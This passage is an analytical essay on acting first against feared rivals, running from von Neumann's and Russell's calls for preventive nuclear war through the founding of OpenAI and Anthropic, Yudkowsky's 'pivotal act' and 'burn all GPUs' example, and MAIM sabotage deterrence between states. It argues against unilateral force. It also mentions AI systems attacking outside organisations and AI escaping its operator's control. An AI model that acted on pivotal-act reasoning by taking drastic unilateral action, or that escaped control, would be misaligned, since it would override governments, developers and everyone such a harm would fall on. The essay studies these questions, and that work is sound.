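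Von Neumann proposed something much closer to a surprise attack. In his best-known remark on the subject, he asked why the United States should bomb the Russians tomorrow rather than today, or at five o'clock rather than at one. The evidence for this remark is weaker than its fame suggests. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* dates it to a 1950 issue of Life magazine, but Blitz traces it to the article Life published after von Neumann's death in 1957. A Business Standard review of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of him says he later backed away from supporting a surprise attack.

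*Book Review*, an essay on the same biography, reconstructs von Neumann's reasoning. In the late 1940s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, so whoever struck first would win. In von Neumann's game theory, a player should assume that the opponent will do whatever serves its interests at the player's expense. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union would attack once it had bombs, so the United States should attack before then.

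### What they predicted and what happened

Both men correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and that there would be a dangerous arms race. They did much worse at predicting what Soviet leaders would do with their new weapons.

In 1945 Russell expected a war that would begin with the total destruction of London. The Otago Daily Times (1947) reported his forecast that a Soviet Union with a store of bombs would make demands in China, Persia, Greece and perhaps north Africa, probably to the point where America would risk war. In a 1948 article he listed six possible futures. Of these, he most wanted an agreement to divide the world into separate zones, but he thought this unlikely, and a Russian return to capitalism even less likely. He expected a war because he did not believe anyone could persuade the Russians that they would lose one.

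The two blocs coexisted, and Soviet communism then collapsed. Russell had listed both outcomes and set them aside. *Book Review* argues that the attack von Neumann advocated proved unnecessary because both sides built forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, and because Soviet leaders did not behave like the perfectly rational players in his theory.

Some well-informed people at the time made better guesses than Russell did. The American diplomat George Kennan argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because they believed communism would win in the end. He recommended patient containment and warned that threats could leave them unable to back down. Blitz finds no sign that Russell ever addressed this argument. Albert Einstein shared Russell's wish for a world government but wanted to start one without the Soviet Union, if necessary, and keep inviting the Soviets to join.

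Russell and von Neumann were both brilliant, but their similar conclusions are weaker confirmation than they may seem, because their errors were probably not independent. Russell had supported appeasing Hitler in the 1930s, and he came to regard this as a mistake that the West was about to repeat with Stalin. Von Neumann had seen the Nazis destroy the scientific world of his youth. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the same comparison between Stalin and Hitler as the logic behind calls for preventive war by Russell, Winston Churchill and others. If the comparison was wrong, it would have misled all of them.

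They may also have underestimated how badly an attack could go. In 1950, after the Soviet Union had the bomb, Time's *Background For War* considered the argument that America's nuclear advantage would never be greater. It concluded that preventive war would still be a blunder, because Soviet forces could take western Europe. The United States would then have to bomb the region, invade it, or leave it under Soviet control.

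Neither Russell nor von Neumann could have started a war, because only the president could order an attack. *American Heritage* notes that generals and members of Congress were making the same arguments, and *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes one general's advice: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." If each of these people had been able to order an attack alone, the unilateralist's curse suggests that one of them probably would have.

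The war they feared never came, but that doesn't prove their forecast wrong, because a person who thinks an event is 60% likely should expect a 40% chance that it won't happen. Suppose someone in 1948 thought two views were equally likely to be right, one putting the chance of a nuclear war at 60% and the other at 10%. Learning that no war happened should lower their confidence in the first view from 50% to about 31%.

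The Cold War also came close to disaster more than once. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both governments feared they were about to fight a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in the air, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The American Prospect (1994) challenges the orthodox history in which deterrence worked "almost seamlessly", and points out that people seldom consider the possibility of American aggression.

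There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be around to study a war that killed everyone. But the war Russell predicted would have left survivors who could have recorded that he was right, so the absence of such a war still counts against his forecast.

A forecast can also be reasonable without being high enough to justify an attack. Suppose a preventive war in 1948 would have done a fifth as much harm as the later war Russell feared, and would certainly have prevented it. Judged purely by results, the preventive war would have been worth fighting only if the later war was more than 20% likely. The near misses make it hard to believe the risk was negligible, but they don't show that it was above 20%. Even with decades of hindsight, there is no agreed way to tell whether the risk was closer to 10% or 60%, and nobody in 1948 was in a better position to know.

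## Founding a rival laboratory to keep others from control

Someone who fears what a rival will do with AI can also try to build it first. OpenAI and Anthropic both began partly for this reason. Founding a laboratory is legal, and a founder who turns out to be wrong about the rival has not attacked anyone. The argument for founding one can still fail at premise 5, because the rival stays in business and can respond.

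The founders' emails and testimony show in unusual detail what they feared and how they responded. OpenAI published many of these documents while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours OpenAI's side.

### OpenAI against Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

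Google already owned DeepMind, then one of the strongest AI laboratories. Musk told the jury in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Larry Page, Google's cofounder, also alarmed him. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalls asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page replying that this would be fine as long as AI survived. This is only Musk's version. Even if it is accurate, a remark about the distant future is weak evidence of how Google would have run its laboratory.

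Musk was alarmed about DeepMind, but his forecast was more modest. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be a good rule for deciding how hard to work, but someone who uses it to decide whether to act first will too often conclude that premise 2 is true.

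The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. That day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. OpenAI gave each member of its founding team another $100,000 a year. Musk testified that after he recruited Sutskever, Page never spoke to him again, so Musk lost any chance of changing Page's mind in private.

OpenAI survived, but it soon needed computing power as well as good researchers. It had been founded as a counterweight to Google, and within two years it was planning to overtake it. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000 of the specialised chips used for training, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and, in time, an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

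### The dispute over Musk's control

That plan required billions of dollars, and in the summer of 2017 the founders agreed to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to own most of it. Altman testified that Musk first suggested he should hold 90% of the equity and spoke of control passing to his children, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026).

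Musk said his control would be temporary. In an email that September, he proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. But his proposal required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one. Any two directors could block an appointment, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority on the seven-member board indefinitely. He called the terms approximate, and a lawyer might have fixed this. As written, they gave his cofounders good reason to doubt that his control would end.

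On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that everyone involved feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They admitted they had kept quiet earlier because they were afraid of losing him and had let the prospect of money influence them. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

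The cofounders refused openly, gave their reasons and bore the consequences. They also considered an option closer to acting first. In November, Brockman wrote in his journal that they had a "great position of power" which could "all go away very quickly", and that they wanted Musk out. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) confirms that they privately considered removing him from the board. They decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be wrong.

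Musk left on his own three months later. His cofounders had lost little by waiting, although they could not have known this in advance. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, he told them that there needed to be a relevant competitor to Google and that he would build it himself. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. They did change, with a lot of money from Microsoft. In 2023 Musk founded xAI. It also tried to hire away OpenAI's staff, according to Altman's testimony as reported in Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

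Keeping Musk from controlling OpenAI did not stop him from building AI. His departure also left nobody of similar weight to counterbalance Altman. In their September email, the cofounders had credited Altman with acting as a counterbalance to Musk, but admitted that they did not fully trust Altman's judgement or understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman six years later.

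### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

By 2020 some people inside OpenAI feared its leaders. Dario Amodei ran the project that built GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. He had seen AI improve steadily as models grew, and expected this to continue. Jack Clark, a colleague who left OpenAI with him, told Kantrowitz in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that if you assume the technology will become as smart as a person, you have to be concerned about safety.

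Amodei did not trust OpenAI's leaders to handle such a technology. He ran the training of its models but did not decide when to release or how to deploy them. Clark said the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views.

There were also personal reasons for the split. An account in To Vima, based on interviews with people at both companies, describes years of quarrels over credit and power. For example, Amodei was angry that Altman and Brockman had left him out of a meeting with former president Obama, and he refused to let Brockman work on the language models. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. Some colleagues saw his interest in safety as a way to take over the company. The quarrels gave him another reason to believe that AI would be safer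 in his hands, but they do not show that his fears about safety were insincere.

Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Before leaving, he wrote a memo distinguishing companies that sell products from companies that work for the public good, and argued that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. OpenAI released ChatGPT in Anthropic's second year, and has since responded to its critics by saying that AI should not belong only to people who think it is too risky for anyone else.

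### The argument that careful developers should lead

The founders of both companies reasoned similarly. They argued that somebody will build powerful AI whatever one person decides, and that whoever leads will make many of the choices about testing and release. They concluded that a careful developer that stays out leaves those choices to someone worse.

Anthropic's founders also hoped to influence their competitors. Kantrowitz describes their early mission as building leading models, adopting safe practices that would pressure others, and publishing what they learned, except the core technical details. Amodei has since argued that if most of the industry behaves well, companies that would not do so on their own will have little choice but to follow.

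How convincing this argument is depends on what the founder fears. A competitor helps prevent one person or company from controlling AI just by surviving, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have, and nobody today controls the technology alone. If the founder fears that someone will build AI carelessly, a competitor helps only by winning or by making others more careful, and it may also make everyone hurry.

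A rough model shows how these effects compare. Let $r$ be the chance of a catastrophe if the feared developer leads and $k$ the chance if the newcomer does. Let $w$ be the chance that the newcomer takes the lead. Suppose the added competition raises the risk by $d$ whoever leads, while the newcomer's example lowers the feared developer's risk by $i$. Founding the company then reduces the overall risk only if

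$$w(r - k) + (1 - w)i > d.$$

If $r$ is 20%, $k$ is 10%, $w$ is 25% and $i$ is two percentage points, the left side is four points. If competition adds two points of risk, the new company lowers the total risk by two points. But if its founders are no more careful than the people they fear, $k$ is also 20% and the left side falls to 1.5 points, so the company raises the total risk by half a point. Founders are more likely to get $k$ wrong than any of the other numbers, because nearly everyone thinks they are more careful than their rivals.

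More than one founder can also make this argument. Suppose three equally careful newcomers each add two points of risk and together have a 50% chance of leading. They would add six points of risk in total and remove an expected six points, so having three companies would cancel out the benefit of having one.

### A faster race or a more careful one

The documents give fairly good evidence that new competitors sped up AI development. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Kantrowitz reports that Google did little with it while OpenAI built one model after another. Competition also changed OpenAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that it had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind. If so, the race that OpenAI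 joined to protect the public led it to give up part of the structure meant to ensure that protection.

Anthropic has faced similar pressure. Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. By then it had raised nearly $20 billion, including $3 billion from Google, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to counter. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, told Kantrowitz that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company, but that it was now large and "normal". By 2026 Anthropic was trying to go public before OpenAI. A company growing that fast seems unlikely to stay close to 75% public good.

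Others might have built these systems anyway. Facebook had thousands of chips by 2017, and Amodei was working at Baidu, a Chinese search company, when he first saw that larger models worked better. Anthropic's founding may also have slowed OpenAI, which lost people who had built its best model. Judging the effect on speed would require knowing whether companies released systems earlier, or tested them less, because a competitor was about to release its own. Internal schedules and emails could show this, but so far courts have mostly made public material related to Musk's complaints.

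There is less evidence for influence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he wanted a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good safety practices. Anthropic pointed out to Fortune (2025) that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. A developer that wanted only to look careful would have less reason to ask for this, though Nvidia suspects established companies of using regulation to keep others out.

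OpenAI has suggested that it influenced Anthropic, rather than the reverse. A spokesperson told Kantrowitz in 2025 that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". Both companies want credit for leading, so their claims are weak evidence. Better evidence would be a burdensome safeguard that other companies adopted soon after Anthropic did, when no law or customer required it. Likewise, a promise to pause shows influence only if competitors make the same promise and keep it.

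In early 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the use of AI in war, and the government barred it from doing business with the department. Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up something valuable, which is better evidence of its sincerity than branding itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. But Anthropic's stand did not keep the Pentagon from getting AI from another company. It would count as influence if OpenAI's contract contained limits that the stand had made easier to demand.

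Musk's second AI company, xAI, is harder to justify by this argument. He testified that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI carries that risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). By his own account, then, he responded to a danger by adding another source of it. That could be right if xAI made other AI companies safer, but its existence alone is no evidence that it did.

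On balance, the case that these companies intensified competition is stronger than the case that they made their rivals more careful, but this does not settle whether they reduced the danger. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved slowly and safely, or it might have reached the same point a few years later with nobody able to challenge it. On premise 5, founding a company proved far more durable than dismissing a chief executive, but none of the feared parties left the race.

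### When competing is uncooperative

A founder who leaves openly and starts a competing company breaks no promise. Anthropic's founders came close to this. Altman knew they wanted to leave OpenAI and tried to keep Dario Amodei, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over their exit. OpenAI lost valuable people, but it had no right to expect them to stay forever.

Musk's conduct is more questionable. While he sat on OpenAI's board, he helped Tesla recruit one of its scientists, Andrej Karpathy, and told an executive at Neuralink, another of his companies, that he had no problem with pitching to OpenAI's staff. He defended this in court by saying that people should be able to work where they want. Karpathy was free to leave, but OpenAI could reasonably expect its directors not to help other companies take its researchers. As Law360 notes, the jury never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk's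 hiring for a rival business had given him "unclean hands".

Taking secrets is also different from hiring people. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through a former engineer, but a judge dismissed the suit in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to misappropriate anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

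Founders who change what they are building can also let down people who helped them because of the original plan. Musk testified that he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. Brockman shared this concern in his 2017 journal, writing that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that he couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit if they might convert it three months later. OpenAI says it never made that commitment. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, Musk had left the board, and OpenAI sent him the announcement in advance. That was fairer than surprising him, but people who had joined or donated to a nonprofit might still have felt misled.

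Amodei told Bloomberg that people who distrust each other should stop arguing and each do their own thing (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In remarks reported by NDTV, he said that founders then answer only for their own successes and mistakes. This is good advice for most businesses, because a bad restaurant mainly hurts its own customers. But if a new AI company makes its competitors hurry, it shares some responsibility for their mistakes. Even if its founders treated those competitors fairly, they are still acting unilaterally towards everyone else an accident would harm.

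## Forcible action against other AI projects

Starting a company to compete with a feared laboratory does not shut that laboratory down, so some people have asked whether a careful developer should use its own AI to shut down everyone else's. This is the most extreme version of the argument for acting first, because the developer would treat every other AI project in the world as a rival and would override governments as well as companies.

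### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls an action that could end the danger a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, defines it as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Writers originally called catastrophes pivotal too, but by late 2021 researchers used the word only for good events that settle the matter or make a good outcome much more likely.

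The definition of "pivotal" is deliberately narrow. Curing cancer would not count, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until a red ace (a good superintelligence) or a black ace (a bad one) turns up. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

This definition doesn't require force. The examples include making people much more intelligent, and running digital copies of researchers so fast that they have decades or centuries to solve the problem. But *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that most people picked up the term from context after 2020 and never read the definition, which may be why many of them associate it with force. A comment under the essay proposes dropping the term because it nudges people towards heroic actions, while people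 mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. Someone looking only for one decisive act may well overlook several modest measures that would work together.

### Yudkowsky's argument

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) starts from the claim that the first group able to destroy the world with AI will not be the only one for long. Because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, Yudkowsky expects five more groups to have this ability within two years. If the leading developers all hold back, they only gain time until weaker ones catch up. Building a weak, safe system doesn't solve the problem either, because it does nothing to stop the next developer from building a lethal one. Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few groups have AI this dangerous, one of them has to use it to stop the rest.

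His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and chose it only to show roughly how much power the task would take. He also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because an AI able to prevent all others from appearing would itself be dangerous, and its makers would have to get it right on the first try.

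The essay is a strange basis for a plan, because Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to build an AI that could do such a thing without killing everyone. By his own argument, a developer who feels ready to try is probably mistaken. He would also accept an AI that carried out the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that much risk is reasonable if nearly everyone will otherwise die, but monstrous if they probably won't.

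The effects of the action would also have to last. If a developer destroyed the world's AI chips, governments could rebuild the factories and would treat the developer as an enemy. The developer would have to hold off their armies and prevent the rebuilding for as long as the danger lasted, or persuade every government to go along, and either would come close to ruling the world. Premise 5, that acting first would still succeed after others react, is therefore much harder to establish here than it was for OpenAI's board.

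### The harm done by the intention

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, published a reply in 2022. He agrees that if the world lets every AGI project continue, one of them will probably cause extinction eventually, but he denies that the first careful developer must therefore stop the others by force. He argues that long before a developer could do that, it would probably have other surprising abilities that it could demonstrate to influential people outside the industry. Those people could then help regulate AI, so the developer would not have to do everything itself.

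Critch's more original point is that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. A developer with such a plan needs staff who are willing to attack other companies' property, and people that hostile to outsiders will find it hard to cooperate with them. As the organisation grows, its employees know each other less well, and anyone who voices an ordinary outside opinion may start to look like a traitor. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) adds that the chief executive would have to wonder whether one of these employees might secretly take the technology and use it against the company to serve a different idea of the greater good.

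Employees also leave and talk. Once other companies hear about the plan, they will fear an attack, perhaps even fear for their physical safety, and hurry to build powerful AI first. If the developer still gets there first, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it, and so would be most tempted to skip safety checks when mistakes are most dangerous.

OpenAI's founders soon went from fearing Google to planning to overtake it, which is some evidence that fear leads to haste. They were acting only on suspicion, and a known plan to attack them would presumably have alarmed them more. The evidence about hiring is weaker. Armies recruit trustworthy people for destructive work, but armies are controlled by military law and civilian governments, and an AI company planning a secret attack would not be.

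Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build that ability. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where it was running, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres going when they lost their connection to the grid. Unless companies acted voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. A legislature could fix some of these problems without giving any company permission to attack another.

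### One act or many

Critch still wants the world to change course, but through a "pivotal process" involving many institutions. He imagines a much more secure internet, with equipment that physically shuts down any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed part of it within their own jurisdictions. He argues that trying to coordinate would be safer, since the change would come in pieces and nobody would have to fear a sudden attack, though he does not claim that the attempt would succeed.

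Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter asked what would happen if the equipment was in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China.

These are fair questions, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* does not answer them. A shutdown system that governments agree on can still be coercive, as any police force is. But governments that build it piece by piece can test each part, object to it or refuse to install it, whereas a company that acts alone gives them no such chance. Involving more institutions also makes it harder for one person to direct that force on the basis of a bad forecast.

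### What else might stop the other projects

Some of Critch's readers objected that listing the problems with a unilateral plan does not show that it is worse than the alternative of getting the major governments to act together. One commenter thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react.

The main evidence for this pessimism came from biology. In gain-of-function research, some scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The risks are easy to understand and there is much less money in it than in AI, yet the world has not banned it. So a frightening demonstration probably would not be enough to make governments ban dangerous AI. Another reader suggested that governments might take an AI more seriously if it could overthrow them, but COVID-19 had already shown that a disease can put great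 strain on a state.

Recent events support both sides to some extent. By September 2026, after several AI systems had attacked outside organisations, Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports these calls, but also that American companies were at odds with their government, and America with China. Amodei argued that companies needed at least a waiver from competition law before they could slow down together. The attacks may have helped to change what the heads of AI companies said, but they had not yet led to a joint rule.

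A realistic comparison also has to include making no such plan at all. Let $S$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if a developer does not plan a pivotal act. Let $q$ be the chance that a developer with a plan gets to carry it out, and $A$ the chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does. If it never gets that far, suppose the fear and haste that the plan causes reduce $S$ by a fraction $f$. Planning the act is then better than not planning it only if

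$$qA + (1-q)(1-f)S > S.$$

Suppose $q$ is 5% and $f$ is 10%. Then $A$ has to be at least 2.9 times as large as $S$. Someone who thinks humanity has only a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the act would raise it to 50%, should favour the plan, which brings the overall chance to about 6.8%. But if $S$ is already above about 34%, the plan does harm even if the act would be certain to work. (With an $f$ of 1%, $A$ would only have to be about 1.2 times $S$, so a great deal depends on how much fear the plan causes.)

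This is why Yudkowsky's argument depends so heavily on his pessimism. If disaster is nearly certain, frightening other companies can't make things much worse. That dependence also means the people most willing to plan a pivotal act will tend to be those who have most overestimated the danger, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

### A developer with no close competitors

Another objection, from the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is that critics such as Critch tend to assume that AI will improve slowly and that several developers will stay at about the same level. That would leave time to show outsiders what AI can do, but a project that suddenly leaps far ahead may not have that time. Kosoy would prefer a trustworthy multinational project, but she asks what a developer that can build safe AI alone should do if such a project isn't possible.

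She proposes commitments that the developer could announce beforehand. The main one is that nobody should predictably come to regret having supported the project or having failed to oppose it. The developer would obey international law, compensate any economy it disrupted, avoid upsetting the balance of power between states, and use superhuman persuasion only to make valid arguments for true conclusions. It could break the law to prevent a catastrophe comparable to a nuclear war, but only as far as absolutely necessary. Her example is sabotaging a laboratory that is about to build a lethal AI, if nobody can persuade the laboratory to stop or get the authorities to act in time.

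This is much less uncooperative than a secret plan to attack everyone, and it would give other developers less reason to race. But nobody could enforce these commitments once the project was more powerful than every government, which is the commitment problem in premise 3. The project would also decide for itself when the exception applied.

A developer would also have difficulty knowing that the leap has happened. One critic asked Kosoy what evidence would show a developer that it was so far ahead, and worried about arguments like von Neumann's for attacking the Soviet Union. She answered that the developer would only have to know, from detailed mathematics and experiments, that its own AI was safe. That is a good condition for using the AI to cure diseases, but it isn't enough for attacking another laboratory, because the developer would also need to know that the other laboratory's AI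 was about to kill people.

### Violence against AI companies

Someone without a powerful AI might wrongly apply the same argument on a much smaller scale, reasoning that AI could kill everyone and an agreement to stop it needs time, so even an attack that only delays a company may be worth it. Such an attack would be a terrible wrong to whoever gets hurt, and the reasoning fails even by its own standards.

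An attack would delay AI development only briefly, because the targeted company would have backups and money, and its competitors would carry on. The political damage could last for years. Suppose an attack delays AI development by a week but lowers the chance of an agreement on a ten-year delay from 10% to 9%. One percentage point of ten years is about five weeks, so the attack loses roughly five weeks of expected delay to gain one. The public would also associate the attack with everyone who warns about AI, including the people inside the companies who argue for caution.

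Sabotage that injures nobody has many of the same effects. Companies would still feel under attack and become more secretive, and governments would still see the attackers as criminals. People with enough public support to stop a dangerous project can get a law passed and have officials enforce it. Without that support, they would be using force against people who dispute the forecast behind it and have never accepted the attackers' right to decide.

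Yudkowsky's 2023 call in *Time* for a global shutdown is compatible with this, since only governments could impose one. People who quote his example about burning chips as encouragement to attack a company ignore his statement that he does not advocate it.

### Deterrence between states

Some states could already use their armies or spies to damage a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states use this ability to deter each other, in a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

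Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated even a nuclear power, and that no promise to use it peacefully would reassure its rivals. They consider the most dangerous step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. This could give one state an overwhelming lead, or leave nobody in control. They argue that rivals could prevent it because the leading projects need huge, visible data centres, depend on fragile supply chains and have lax security.

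The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a state that launches nuclear weapons expects the victim to retaliate. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state that gets too close to superintelligence expects to lose its project to sabotage, even though it has attacked nobody yet. Such sabotage would usually be preventive rather than preemptive.

If deterrence works, it has an advantage over founding a competitor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence slows down both sides, while each side in a race makes the other hurry. It is much less clear whether deterrence would work.

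### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A state can only sabotage a dangerous project that it knows about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. A state that watches only hardware could miss a better algorithm, or mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a bid to dominate the world. Closer spying would help, but the rival might reasonably suspect the spies of stealing its methods.

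False alarms are a serious problem because truly dangerous projects should be rare. Suppose that in any three-month period there is a 2% chance that the rival is close to superintelligence. Its adversary's spies would notice 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the periods when nothing was wrong. An alarm would then be correct only about 27% of the time. Over five years without any real danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The adversary could ask for more evidence each time, but if progress is very fast it may think waiting is too dangerous.

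Fear of such a mistake could also lead each side to strike first. Schelling described this spiral for armed opponents, and AI Frontiers describes it for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are partly right, since states can already spy on and sabotage each other. Their proposal also includes inspections and regular talks, which should reduce mistakes. But they hope states will become more accepting of sabotage against AI projects, and a state with a bad forecast or other motives could exploit that acceptance.

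Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which would make it useless as a warning line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that a threat can be vague and still work. They give the example of the American power grid, which nobody has taken down with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. But a power cut is obvious to everyone, and a state knows when it has attacked a power grid. A company that automates its research step by step might cross a vague line without realising it, especially since most leading AI companies already plan to automate research.

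A group of analysts at the research organisation RAND doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the analysts argue that a state that gives up its project voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If winning the race would be worth 20 times what the state would lose to sabotage, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above about 5%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

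That protection can also undermine deterrence, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. But companies have good reasons to improve their security, if only to stop criminals from stealing dangerous systems. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. An adversary would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting something close to a war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid security measures that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but a rival may find it hard to distinguish such measures from ordinary security.

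Deterrence may still be better than an unrestrained race. That depends heavily on whether states set up inspections and talks before a crisis, since the threat of sabotage alone does little to prevent false alarms.

### Announced threats and secret plans

An announced limit on AI projects, like the threat that Russell proposed in public, gives the rival a chance to stop, negotiate, or show that the accusation is false. Other states can also object that the limit is unreasonable. If the plan is secret, the rival learns what it supposedly did wrong only after the attack, if at all. Unlike a secret plan, a threat can also succeed without anyone carrying it out.

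A conditional threat works only if the rival believes that it will be safe if it complies. If the United States would sabotage Chinese projects whatever China did, China would have no reason to hold back. The threat therefore also depends on a promise, so someone who is certain that no promise can hold (premise 3) can't consistently expect the threat to work.

MAIM falls partly on each side of this distinction. The proposal favours open discussion of thresholds, but it also accepts covert sabotage and says that this can deter even if nobody knows who did it. It describes early acts of sabotage as a way to signal that a rival has crossed a line. But if a data centre fails for no apparent reason, its owner may blame faulty equipment or the wrong country, and have no idea what to stop doing. To work as a signal, the sabotage would need at least a private message to accompany it.

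Some people who want the United States to have ways of enforcing an AI agreement would say less in public about using force. Jeremie Harris, a cofounder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, was asked in a 2026 interview whether to get bombs ready in case data centres went rogue. He said he disagreed with Yudkowsky on this, and that "certain things don't have to be said" (Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). An open threat can anger the public and give a rival time to prepare. It can also force the state that makes it to choose later between attacking and losing credibility. But a threat cannot deter a rival that has not heard it, so the state would have to convey it privately.

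Harris also thinks the US Senate would not ratify a treaty with China, and that the two presidents are more likely to strike a deal after an AI accident kills many people. He adds that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. Without verification, even a rival that complied couldn't prove it, and an announced threat would lose much of its advantage over a secret plan.

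Announcing a threat does not give the actor the right to make it, either. If an AI company told its competitors to shut down or face an attack, it would be blackmailing them, however clearly it stated its conditions. Critch counts such threats among the forcible methods he opposes. States have a stronger claim than companies to use force in self-defence, and can make agreements that bind their own companies. Even so, a state that threatens a foreign laboratory is imposing its forecast on people who had no say in it.

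## Imminence, last resort and the available alternatives

A forecast about a rival can be correct even if the rival has so far done nothing wrong. The chair has not released an untested system or tried to win over the colleague the other two are worried about. May the trustees harm her for something she has not done? Philosophers and lawyers have studied this question most carefully in the case of war, where the harm is killing. They usually also require that nothing milder would work, so their debate bears on premise 3 as well.

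### Waiting for the attack

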